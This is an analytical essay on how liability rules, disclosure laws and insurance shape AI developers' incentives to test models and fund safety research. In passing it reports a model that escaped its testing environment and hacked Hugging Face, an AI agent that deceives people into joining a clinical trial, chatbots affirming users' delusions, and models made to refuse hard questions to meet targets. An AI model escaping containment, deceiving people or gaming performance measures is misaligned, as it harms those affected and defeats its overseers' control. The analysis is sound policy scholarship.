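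### From a test result to a verdict

Suppose that before the killing in the opening case, an engineer simulated month-long conversations with deluded users and found that the model affirmed the delusions in 3% of the conversations. She wrote a report, a colleague proposed delaying the release for two months of retraining, and the developer released the model on schedule. When the mother's estate sues, it can demand the report and the proposal in discovery, the stage before trial in which each side must hand over relevant evidence.

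The engineer's report helps the estate prove causation because it shows that the model affirms delusions without unusual prompting. It also shows that the developer knew about the danger, and the colleague's proposal identifies a precaution the developer could have taken. The jury might add punitive damages because the developer went ahead anyway. If nobody had run the simulation, the estate could still argue that the developer was careless, but it would struggle to show conscious disregard for safety.

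This can make a worthwhile test unprofitable. In a hypothetical case, a strictly liable developer suspects that its model has a flaw that causes $10 million of harm a year. A $0.5 million test would locate the flaw, and a $2 million repair would reduce the harm to $2 million. Victims can prove that the model caused 40% of the harm if they lack the developer's internal records, and 90% if they have them.

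| Developer's choice | Harm | Share victims can prove | Damages | Cost of test and repair | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | $10m | 40% | $4m | $0 | $4m |
| Test and repair, if records made no difference | $2m | 40% | $0.8m | $2.5m | $3.3m |
| Test and repair, if records help victims | $2m | 90% | $1.8m | $2.5m | $4.3m |
| Test without repair, if records help victims | $10m | 90% | $9m | $0.5m | $9.5m |

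Testing and repairing would reduce the total cost to society from $10 million to $4.5 million. The developer would do both if the records made no difference in court, but the extra $1 million in damages makes it cheaper not to test. But once the developer has run the test, it has a very strong reason to make the repair, because leaving the flaw in place would cost $9.5 million plus any punitive damages. The threat of discovery therefore discourages developers from looking for flaws but encourages them to fix the ones they already know about.

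### Chemicals that nobody tested

Legal scholars developed this argument for toxic substances. Ramakrishnan cites a 1997 article in which Margaret Berger explained why a corporation might rationally decide that testing and disclosure are not in its interest. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) explains that someone who develops cancer decades after using a product must produce scientific research showing that the product can cause that kind of illness. Victims can rarely afford such research, and government laboratories study few chemicals. A manufacturer that does no research of its own will therefore usually escape liability, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

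A manufacturer that tests its products faces what Wagner calls a "penalty for knowledge". Some courts excuse a company whose testing was state of the art if only later advances in science revealed the hazard. Other courts do not recognise this defence, and plaintiffs can usually choose where to sue. A jury may also decide that a good testing programme fell slightly short, in which case the company loses its defence and its research helps the plaintiff.

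Wagner examined 43 little-studied chemicals to see whether companies behave this way. Each chemical typically had ten to a thousand times as many patents mentioning it as toxicity studies on it. The correlation between patents and long-term animal studies was only 0.09, so the chemicals inventors used most were not the ones scientists had tested most. Of 195 studies of effects on people, 95% had authors from universities or research institutions, which suggests that manufacturers published little safety research of their own.

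These figures fit Wagner's theory, but they do not show that liability caused the shortage of research. A chemical with thousands of patented uses can need only a limited number of safety studies. Manufacturers also have little commercial reason to test for hazards that customers don't know about. Wagner found a moderate correlation of about 0.6 between patents and epidemiological studies, which look for disease in groups of people. The most widely used chemicals may therefore have attracted more of at least one kind of research.

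Wagner's argument applies to latent harms, which appear long after exposure and could have many causes. In most of the current chatbot suits, by contrast, a family can read the transcript and see what the model wrote. Harms that develop slowly across many users are more like those from chemicals. For example, the eight states suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT harms critical thinking. Proving that would require comparing large groups of people over several years, and OpenAI holds much of the necessary data.

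Wagner (2024) argues in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* that many corporations have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling the research that plaintiffs need. A chatbot developer may therefore risk more liability by running a long-term study of emotional dependence than by testing how its model answers a suicidal user, since the user's family could prove a bad answer without the developer's test.

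### Shortened tests and internal objections

The suits against OpenAI rely heavily on the company's conduct before it released its models. The Raines allege that Sam Altman brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 to beat Google's Gemini by a day, which compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. They also say he overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Ramakrishnan lists several other complaints with similar allegations. First County Bank also alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

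According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states make related claims about later models, arguing that warnings from whistleblowers and other internal watchdogs should have alerted OpenAI to the dangers and that the company hurried from one model to the next without enough testing. The states also cite OpenAI's admissions about the model that escaped its testing environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

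The allegations about shortened tests give developers a reason to test more, which is the opposite of what Wagner's theory predicts. The effect of using staff objections as evidence is less clear. These objections help plaintiffs only because an employee raised them and somebody recorded or remembered them, so a company could respond by giving its safety staff more time or by discouraging them from putting their worries in writing.

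OpenAI's admissions raise a similar problem, because a developer that expects a frank account of a failure to be quoted in a complaint may decide not to publish one. It has more choice about disclosure when the failure never leaves its own computers. If a model breaks into another company's systems, the victim may discover it, so the developer gains less by staying silent. Iowa's claim goes further by making the testing itself a source of liability. If Iowa wins, developers will have good reason to build more secure testing environments, but they may also test dangerous abilities less often, particularly if the court does not explain what precautions would have been enough.

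### Testing as a defence

OpenAI's defence against the Raines relies on its testing of GPT-4o. The company cites its published safety scorecard as evidence that the model passed, and says it continues to test its models after release and updates them based on the results. A developer that had chosen not to test its models could not make this argument. Evidence of careful work had already helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's defamation claim.

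*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough safety documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers. Courts consider industry practice, so a developer that can show it followed a recognised framework has a better defence. But a developer cannot excuse a failure to test by showing that its rivals don't test either. In a 1932 case, a court held that a tugboat's lack of a working radio receiver was a breach of duty, even though tugboats commonly had none, because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

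Kierans and colleagues support their argument with examples from nuclear power and aviation. They cite research, based partly on work with judges, lawyers and insurers, that found good governance records can significantly reduce a nuclear operator's liability. But regulators already require companies in these industries to keep extensive records. The examples therefore show that records can help a company that has to test anyway, but are weaker evidence that a company would gain by testing more than the law requires.

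This defence also rewards developers for running tests that their models will pass, because those results look better in court, even though a harder test that reveals a weakness may do more to improve the model. A plaintiff's expert can ask why the developer never tested long conversations, for example, but the plaintiff may struggle to find one. Ramakrishnan points out that many of the best-qualified people used to work for the developers, still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to their models.

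The plaintiff must also show that running the missing test would have led the developer to find and fix the problem. Weil thinks this will often be too hard to prove because AI models are opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Under this rule, a developer that carelessly failed to test whether its chatbot affirms users' delusions would gain little from its ignorance when the chatbot affirmed one. Ramakrishnan considers Calabresi's version of the rule especially generous to plaintiffs, but he finds similar tendencies throughout negligence law.

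Lawsuits can also produce safety information that the developer would never have published. Jacob and Shapira (2022), in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, consider this a major advantage of negligence. To prove fault, plaintiffs investigate how a company made its decisions, and what they find can warn customers away from risky companies. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, similarly argues that lawsuits generate useful information about the costs and benefits of precautions, partly because each side has a strong interest in challenging the other's evidence. Ramakrishnan cites research showing that private lawyers' investigations directly helped start some American car recalls.

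Strict liability and Ramakrishnan's own behavioural malfunction doctrine would both give plaintiffs less reason to investigate, since they could win without proving fault. He accepts this drawback, partly because he thinks it is unfair to make an injured family pay for an investigation that mainly benefits other people. He also expects plaintiffs to keep investigating, because juries award more when a company has behaved badly. Under any rule, a settlement can keep the facts private. Character.AI and Google, for example, settled with Megan Garcia and other families before a trial could bring out the evidence.

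### How the liability rule changes the incentive to test

Shavell (1992) found that strict liability gives a potential injurer the right incentive to learn about risks, while the effect of negligence depends on how courts apply it. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises this result and extends it to people who buy insurance. A developer that pays for all the harm it causes will want any information that helps it prevent harm at low cost. If victims in the earlier example could always prove causation, not testing would cost the developer $10 million, while testing and repairing the model would cost $4.5 million. Strict liability fails in the table because most of the harm from an untested model never leads to damages.

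A negligence rule can give developers a stronger incentive to test. If testing and repairing counts as reasonable care, the developer pays $2.5 million for these precautions and owes nothing for the remaining harm. If it doesn't test and a court finds this careless, it pays $4 million. Testing is therefore cheaper on average as long as the chance of such a finding is above 62.5%. If that finding is certain, testing is cheaper even if juries wrongly reject the developer's defence half the time, since its expected cost would be $3.4 million.

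Negligence liability encourages testing only if courts ask what the developer should have known, as well as what it actually knew. If they ask only what it knew, a developer can avoid liability by not testing its model. Wagner reports Shavell's conclusion that a company facing this kind of rule may choose not to obtain information even when it is very cheap.

Under strict liability, evidence of fault matters less because the plaintiff no longer needs it to win. It still affects punitive damages and, in practice, awards for pain and suffering, so internal objections would still put a developer at legal risk. Legislators could abolish these awards, but Ramakrishnan thinks this would have a serious drawback, because ordinary compensation can be too small to make companies careful. He also argues that strict liability makes evidence of causation more damaging to the developer, since causation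 becomes most of what the plaintiff has to prove.

In one example, a developer is deciding how to release a model that hackers could misuse. It can keep the model on its own computers and log how customers use it, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. Publishing makes misuse more likely, but also makes it harder for a victim to prove which model the hacker used.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model would cause $10 million of harm if its developer hosted it and $20 million if the developer published its weights. Victims could trace 80% of the harm to the developer if the model were hosted, but only 20% if it were published. Under strict liability, the developer would pay $8 million for hosting and $4 million for publishing, so it would save $4 million by choosing the release that does twice as much harm. Under negligence, if a court would consider hosting reasonable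 and publication unjustified, the developer would pay nothing for hosting and $4 million for publishing. Negligence therefore favours the safer release, but the developer would still publish if doing so earned it an extra $5 million.

Some developers publish weights for good reasons, such as letting outside researchers study the model, and a court could consider those benefits in a negligence case. A developer that hosts its model can also reduce the evidence against it by deleting its logs sooner. Wagner quotes a 1987 newspaper report on document destruction, which said that teaching companies which records never to create was as important as teaching them which to destroy.

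### Investigations run by lawyers

Companies that have suffered cyberattacks face a similar problem, because an investigation may reveal careless security. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) describe how lawyers came to dominate the response to such attacks, partly because they promise to keep the findings confidential. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects material that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege*, a guide for companies by the law firm Morrison Foerster, advises having outside lawyers hire and direct the technical investigators, and warns that plaintiffs and regulators seize on investigators' candid remarks.

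Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed lawyers and specialists in security, risk and insurance. According to FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, lawyers told them they had tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring weaknesses, such as reports with red labels. The technology news site The Stack reports that investigators often had to omit any statement of best security practices. Schwarcz and colleagues concluded that, in many cases, these habits significantly weaken a company's ability to learn from an attack and prevent the next one. Their interviews show how this happens but cannot measure how many later attacks it allowed.

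Avoiding written records would be especially damaging to alignment research. If a model starts affirming delusions in the sixth week of a conversation, engineers need the transcript, the model's training history and a frank discussion of what might have gone wrong, but a lawyer might prefer a short oral briefing. The developer could still add a filter for talk of conspiracies without knowing why the model misbehaved. Filtering creates far fewer records than research, so fear of legal discovery gives developers another reason to prefer it.

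Legal privilege may be getting less reliable. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* reported in February 2025 that recent federal decisions had made it harder for companies to protect documents about data breaches. Companies might respond by writing less down, or by sharing their findings more freely among their own staff, since restricting access no longer guarantees secrecy.

Lawsuits do not stop all disclosure. OpenAI published its retrained model's remaining failures after the Raines sued, and Google disclosed that it had mistakenly penalized a model's written reasoning. But OpenAI's figures showed a large improvement, which is good publicity, and outsiders cannot tell how many worse results companies have withheld.

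### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) now require developers of the most advanced models to disclose some of their safety practices. Ramakrishnan explains that both laws cover protocols and precautions against certain catastrophic kinds of misuse. Developers must also have protocols to stop models from causing such harm on their own. California's definition of this harm includes cases where a model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A chatbot that only agrees with a user's delusions probably falls outside these laws.

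A plaintiff can compare a developer's conduct with its published protocol. If a developer says it tests every new model for the ability to attack power stations and then releases one without the test, the plaintiff does not need internal documents to show that the developer broke its own rules. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise as little as the law allows.

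Disclosure laws can also reduce testing. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses companies that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. As an invented example, suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The company earns $10 million if customers learn it is safe, $3 million if they learn it is dangerous, and $6 million if they know it is untested. If the law requires the company to publish any results, testing brings in $6.5 million on average, only $0.5 million more than not testing.

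If disclosure is voluntary, a company that gets a bad result can say nothing, and customers cannot tell whether it found a danger or never tested. They become a little suspicious of all silent companies, each of which earns perhaps $5.5 million. Testing now brings in $7.75 million on average, $2.25 million more than not testing. The company would therefore pay for a $1 million test if disclosure were voluntary but not if it were mandatory. Because more companies test, customers hear about more good results, though they never hear about the bad ones. Polinsky and Shavell show that society can be better off under voluntary disclosure for this reason.

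They reach essentially the same conclusion for companies that face negligence liability. Under strict liability, the two disclosure rules have the same effect, because customers expect full compensation for any harm and so don't care how risky the product is. That assumption does not fit chatbots well. No payment fully compensates someone for a child's death, and a user who doubts he could prove his case has good reason to care about the risk.

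SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly avoid the problem because they cover a developer's precautions as well as its discoveries. A developer must describe its safety protocols even if it has avoided learning about its model. But this duty does not guarantee that the protocols include difficult tests.

Polinsky and Shavell note that mandatory disclosure would be clearly desirable if the government could also perfectly control how much companies test. Ramakrishnan wants the law to move in that direction. He suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate their models' risks, but doubts that any change to liability would be enough. He would therefore require developers to investigate and give independent experts or officials the power to check their work. Regulators would still have to decide which tests to require. American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for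 a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. A rule for chatbots could similarly require developers to test single questions but not conversations that last for weeks.

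## Harms too large to pay for, and the part insurers play

A company cannot lose more than it has, so a developer may be unable to pay everything it owes, contrary to the assumption behind the invented figures so far. A model that helped someone release a pathogen or shut down a power grid could do more damage than even the largest developer could pay for, which would make the developer judgment-proof. It would pay nothing for harm beyond its assets, so the threat of damages gives it no reason to prevent that part of the harm.

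### A developer that cannot pay

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a powerful model in two ways. One carries a 1% chance of $1 trillion in property damage. The other carries a 1% chance of $5 trillion in damage but earns the developer considerably more if nothing goes wrong.

Suppose the developer has $800 billion. Under strict liability, either disaster would take all of it, so the developer's expected damages are $8 billion for each release. Society's expected loss is $10 billion for the first and $50 billion for the second. Since the developer's expected liability is the same for both, it chooses the release that earns more.

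A negligence rule can treat a safer release differently from a more dangerous one, because a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing. If the safer release would certainly satisfy a jury and the more dangerous one would not, choosing the safer one saves $8 billion in expected damages. If the safer release had only a one-in-four chance of satisfying the jury, choosing it would still save $2 billion. The developer gains financially from the safer choice only if the saving is larger than the extra amount the dangerous release would earn.

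The example also shows which research strict liability fails to reward. A way to limit the damage from the larger disaster to $1 trillion instead of $5 trillion would be worth nothing to this developer. A way to halve the chance of disaster would be worth $4 billion to it, although society would gain up to $25 billion. Testing that prevents a disaster protects the company under any rule, so Ramakrishnan goes too far in saying that under strict liability a company's lawyers could no longer argue that good testing protects it from insolvency.

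A second example from Ramakrishnan shows a related weakness of negligence. A developer with $5 billion can choose among three safety programmes to reduce the risk of a disaster that would do $200 billion of damage. He gives the cost of each programme and the risk that remains, and the other columns are calculated from those figures. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Safety programme | Programme cost | Chance of disaster | Cost to society | Developer, strict liability | Developer, negligence, if "advanced" is enough | Developer, negligence, if only "comprehensive" is enough |
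|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200 | 200 |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced programme if the court accepts that as reasonable care. But the Hand formula requires the comprehensive programme, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. If the court applies that standard, the developer finds it cheaper to buy the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and comprehensive programmes. On his figures, the incentive is strong enough only for the advanced one, and only if the court requires less care than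 the Hand formula does.

Some developers could survive a much larger judgment than others. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which could survive one of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. OpenAI and Anthropic might have gone bankrupt without more money from investors, though Trout used mid-2025 figures and both companies have grown a great deal since.

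A company close to bankruptcy may have a reason to gamble. Suppose a developer has $2 billion and owes $3 billion, so its owners expect to get nothing. A rushed release has a 20% chance of earning $5 billion and an 80% chance of causing $5 billion of harm. On average, the release costs society $3 billion. But the owners have a 20% chance of keeping $4 billion and are no worse off if the release fails, so neither liability rule deters them.

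Trout cites studies in which companies with low operating margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. But he also describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company that mainly fears a ruinous lawsuit may take more care than is ideal, because bankruptcy would cost its owners the company's future profits as well as its present assets. A prosperous developer might therefore be more careful than the table suggests.

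### Punitive damages for near misses

Nobody can collect $1 trillion from a developer after a disaster, so Weil would charge for the risk earlier. If a model causes harm that its developer can pay for, but in a way that suggests the result could easily have been far worse, Weil would let the court add punitive damages. These damages would equal the chance that the same conduct would have caused an uninsurable disaster, multiplied by the average damage from such a disaster.

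Weil applies this to the AI agent that deceives and pressures people into joining a clinical trial. Suppose the drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, and the jury finds that deploying the agent also carried a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from the possible disaster is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 for their injury.

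An award of this kind would make some research far more valuable to the developer. Suppose the developer has $50 billion and could cut the chance of disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. Under ordinary damages, that improvement is worth only $50 million to the developer, because it can't pay more than its $50 billion. If the punitive award fell in proportion to the risk, the improvement would save it another $1 billion.

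These figures assume that the smaller accident is certain to happen and to reach court. If it happened only one time in ten, the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect. An even rarer accident would require an award that the developer could not pay either.

Existing law makes the plan difficult. Plaintiffs could seldom prove the malice or recklessness that punitive damages require, and courts dislike awards that are many times the ordinary damages, as this one would be at 200 times. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change both rules. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a harm that never happened, and if it chose 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would fall by $1.8 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such estimates, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. That is fair, but few other policies use the estimate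 directly to set how much one company must pay.

He accepts a more basic objection. The plan needs small accidents that give warning of large ones, and developers may prevent the small ones without reducing the catastrophic risk. After the clinical trial case, for instance, a developer could block its agents from recruiting patients. That would end this kind of lawsuit without changing the agents' tendency to deceive people. Research into the deception itself would cost more and might prevent no additional lawsuits.

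Weil's answer is to make the award depend on how closely the two risks are connected. The award would be large only if the most cost-effective way of preventing the small accident would also have made the disaster less likely. This stops the law from rewarding developers for merely removing the warnings. The rule does not help if a dangerous model causes no small accidents, because then nobody sues. Weil sees no strong reason to expect this, but he admits it might call for a different policy.

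He would also require developers to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer would then start paying for the risk when it released the model, instead of after an accident. A developer that could not persuade an insurer or its own investors to cover the risk could not release the model.

### Insurance for nuclear power

American nuclear operators have faced a similar requirement since 1957, when the Price-Anderson Act limited their liability and obliged them to insure up to the limit. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a version for the most advanced AI. Developers alone would be liable, without proof of fault, for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. He would cap their liability, arguing that a cap much above, say, $200 billion would reduce AI development without making developers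 more careful.

No single insurer would take on so much risk, so insurers would have to pool their money, as they do in American Nuclear Insurers. Trout expects such a pool to pay for safety research because it would have no competitors to copy the results. In the earlier example of five developers, none would pay for a $0.7 million research programme that the others could copy. One insurer covering all five would save the whole $0.8 million in claims, so it could profitably pay for the research. If each developer had a different insurer, each insurer would have as little reason to pay for the research as the developers did.

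Nuclear insurers also inspect plants. Engineers from American Nuclear Insurers visit them and send recommendations to the operators. A mutual insurer owned by the operators requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects plants. When one utility did not act on the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive lost his job.

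In a later article, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) credits these insurers with good forecasts as well. In the 1970s they expected about one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which was the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time estimated one in every 20,000 years. Serious incidents have since become more than ten times rarer, but a federal agency was regulating the same plants, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the insurers.

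Weil opposes a Price-Anderson Act for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers or their insurers should bear the risk of the worst disasters. Trout's proposed liability cap would be well above what a developer could pay, so it would give up little that a court could have collected.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the tiers of cover under the Paris Convention, an international agreement on nuclear liability: at least €700 million from private insurers, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states jointly. The three tiers combined would pay for less than 0.2% of a $1 trillion disaster. The paper also warns of disputes over what would count as an insurable AI incident.

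For losses that private insurers cannot bear, Trout (2024) proposes in a companion paper that the government charge developers a fee for each training run, based on computing power. A fee based only on computing power would not fall when a developer made its model safer, so it would encourage research only if the government spent the money on research.

The liability rule affects what a pooled insurer would want researchers to discover. Under negligence, though not under strict liability, a discovery that raised the standard of care could expose all of the insurer's customers to new claims. In his 2025 article, Trout concludes that an insurer facing this risk would help careless developers reach the existing standard but might have little interest in raising it.

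Under either rule, an insurer may still prefer blocking to research, because it pays the claims but earns nothing from useful answers. Trout notes that insurers care about a product's quality only as far as it affects liability. If a cheap filter would prevent the same claims as a year of research, the insurer has good reason to ask for the filter. The developer can offer to pay a higher premium instead, but it will do so only if refusing requests would cost it more than the increase.

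### The record of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers will do much to make AI safer. They point to cyber insurance, which they say has done little to reduce the risk of attacks in more than two decades.

Cyber insurers began with poor data, because companies had no duty to report most attacks and good reasons to keep them secret. The claims data that insurers later collected became less useful as attackers changed their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

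Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires that missed technical details, and an insurer that asked for a proper inspection risked losing the customer to a competitor. Premiums therefore depended mainly on a company's revenue or industry, and a company that improved its security often paid no less than before.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect many AI risks to be even harder for insurers to manage. Insurers can count self-driving car crashes, but they may never learn that a hacker used a chatbot to write malware, and experts do not agree on which safeguards work. Insurers might then focus on reducing liability instead of harm, by supplying lawyers or demanding symbolic precautions. After cyberattacks, they already supply some of the lawyers who limit what investigators write down.

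Trout replied to them in his 2026 article. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though he did the underlying research before he joined. He points out that insurers had even less information when they first covered nuclear plants, and that testing an AI system for dangerous behaviour is cheap by comparison. Cyber insurers have also improved, and now scan customers' systems continuously and generally require controls such as a second login step.

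Trout argues that even crude premiums help, because they rise as a company deploys more AI and so give it a reason to deploy less. But if two developers of the same size pay the same premium, the one that spends more on research gets no reward from its insurer.

In July 2026, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) set out a more detailed plan. Its co-authors include Weil and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers. The paper proposes that insurers base premiums partly on how well a system performs in tests, and repeat the tests often, since claims data on AI go out of date quickly. This would reward safety research directly. It would also give developers a reason to test their models, because those that refused might get no cover.

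Trout and colleagues cite a project in which researchers used insurers' records of malpractice claims to find safer ways of giving anaesthetics. Deaths fell sharply, and premiums fell too. However, frontier models change every few months, which anaesthetics did not, and none of this yet shows that insurers can assess the risks of such models. AIUC also has a commercial interest in saying that they can.

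Both sides want laws requiring companies to disclose more about AI risks and safeguards, and Trout concedes that ordinary competing insurers would probably do little about catastrophic risk. In his 2025 article, he proposes requiring a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for catastrophes alone, from a specialised pool or, preferably, a mutual that the developers own. He would bar them from using a captive because it is not independent enough to restrain the company that owns it. A captive is a subsidiary that insures only its parent.

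### Insurers' withdrawal in 2026

Most insurers have been moving away from covering AI. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies, according to a news report cited in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff might trigger the exclusion just by mentioning AI in the complaint.

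Approval lets an insurer exclude AI but does not require it to. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Many existing policies still cover AI because they do not mention it. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, this silent cover accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Insurers have not priced this risk, so they do not reward customers for choosing a safer model.

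A few companies sell insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. CSIS reports limits of up to $25 million per customer from Armilla AI and $50 million from AIUC. Munich Re, a large insurer, sells a policy that pays out if an AI system misses an agreed performance target. Such a policy can encourage research into accuracy, but if the target counts only wrong answers, a developer can also meet it by making the model refuse difficult questions.

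Developers can buy little insurance compared with what they may owe. OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover by October 2025, while Anthropic is paying its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure.

Broader liability would increase demand for this scarce cover. In the abstract of *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Mark Geistfeld argues that it could also leave the people it is meant to protect worse off. Many accident victims already have health insurance. Under strict liability, he explains, they would pay twice to insure against the same injury, once through their health premiums and again through the price of AI products, which would include the developer's liability insurance.

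Suppose, using invented figures, that strict liability prevented $3 million more in injuries each year than negligence would, but duplicate insurance cost users an extra $5 million. Users would be $2 million a year worse off, even though the product was safer. This argument against strict liability is strongest for ordinary injuries to paying users. It is weaker for bystanders, who do not pay the product's price, and for losses that health insurance does not cover, such as a family's loss of a parent's income.

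When insurers withdraw cover, the effect on research depends on whether the developer can pay for the harm it causes. A developer that can pay still has its own money at stake, perhaps more than before, since no insurer will absorb the loss. But it has no insurer to share the cost of research that its rivals can copy. A developer without enough money to pay for the harm no longer faces a premium, the one regular charge that might have reflected harm beyond its assets, and is back in the position of the $5 billion company in the table.

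Businesses that use AI may lose insurance cover too, and they can recover little from the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Some customers will use less AI as a result. In one survey that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed its introduction because they feared errors and malfunctions. Others would pay more for a reliable model, which gives developers a reason to do the research, as in Tsoy's model of travel agencies and their chatbot provider. But a hospital or a bank can rarely test a frontier model properly. Unless an insurer or other independent body does so, the developer will find it hard to charge more for improvements its customers cannot see.

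## Rules designed to reward research over blocking

Lawmakers and judges can change what a developer gains by blocking outputs or by improving its model. They can do this by changing which harms the developer pays for or what a victim has to prove, or by requiring safety work directly. Proposals can be compared by whether they leave developers free to give useful answers, make research into better behaviour profitable, encourage developers to test their models and disclose the results, and still work when the harm is larger than the developer could pay for.

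### Liability for clear malfunctions

Ramakrishnan's behavioural malfunction doctrine would let a jury find a developer negligent based only on a transcript of clearly wrong behaviour. In a stronger version, the judge would tell the jury to find for the plaintiff unless the developer proved it had taken care.

American courts use two versions of *res ipsa loquitur*, the doctrine behind this proposal. One requires that the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury. This test is of little use here, because a careful developer controls its chatbot just as exclusively as a careless one. The other requires that such accidents ordinarily happen because people in the defendant's position were negligent. Ramakrishnan prefers this version but thinks judges need more guidance, which his definitions of a malfunction would supply. Product law in many states already has a similar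 rule. If a new car's brakes fail on its first trip, for instance, a jury may infer a defect without knowing which part failed.

The doctrine works best for malfunctions such as the one in the opening case and does not apply to most misuse. A model that writes code for a criminal has done what its developer built it to do, so the victim would still have to prove carelessness, perhaps by showing that the developer did not use readily available monitoring.

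A plausible but mistaken diagnosis would not be enough on its own to get a plaintiff's case to a jury, because the answer is not clearly flawed. Harder cases depend on how courts define a malfunction. One of Ramakrishnan's definitions covers conduct that would be a crime or intentional wrong if a person did it. A dangerous schedule for tapering off epilepsy medication would not qualify if a person could have written it in good faith. It might still meet his second definition, which covers violations of society's clear expectations of safety. His third definition, conduct that contradicts the developer's own intentions, could lead developers to publish vaguer specifications. He partly guards against this by also counting intentions that a developer would be negligent not to have.

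The doctrine could encourage research, as the earlier example shows. A developer receives a million questions a year, and each answer earns it $0.50 and causes $1 of expected harm. Suppose that $0.30 of the harm comes from clear malfunctions and the rest from misuse and plausible mistakes, and that a $0.2 million research programme would cut the malfunction harm to $0.05 per answer. If the developer had to pay for all the harm and refusals cost it nothing, it would refuse the questions with or without the research. If it had to pay only for malfunctions, it would make a profit of $0.2 million by answering without the research and $0.25 million with it, so it would answer and do the research.

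That result assumes that juries always infer fault. If the developer could persuade half of them it had been careful, the research would save only $0.125 million in damages and would no longer be worth its cost. The doctrine therefore rewards research most when juries rarely excuse a careful developer, which is when it is closest to strict liability. Ramakrishnan is right that negligence law could spare victims much of the burden of proof, but it would not give developers the same reason to reduce residual risk.

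Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, would keep that incentive. An injured third party would have to show that the AI system's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The original developer would then be liable, however careful it had been. For torts that depend on the wrongdoer's state of mind, courts would presume that the system had whatever state of mind they would infer from similar conduct by a human. But human carelessness is also a tort, so the bill might cover some plausible mistakes and bring back some of the pressure to refuse.

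Ramakrishnan's stronger version would also encourage testing, because a developer without test records would have little to show the jury. Under either version, a plaintiff could rely on the transcript, so a worried engineer's report would add less to the developer's risk of losing, though it could still lead to punitive damages.

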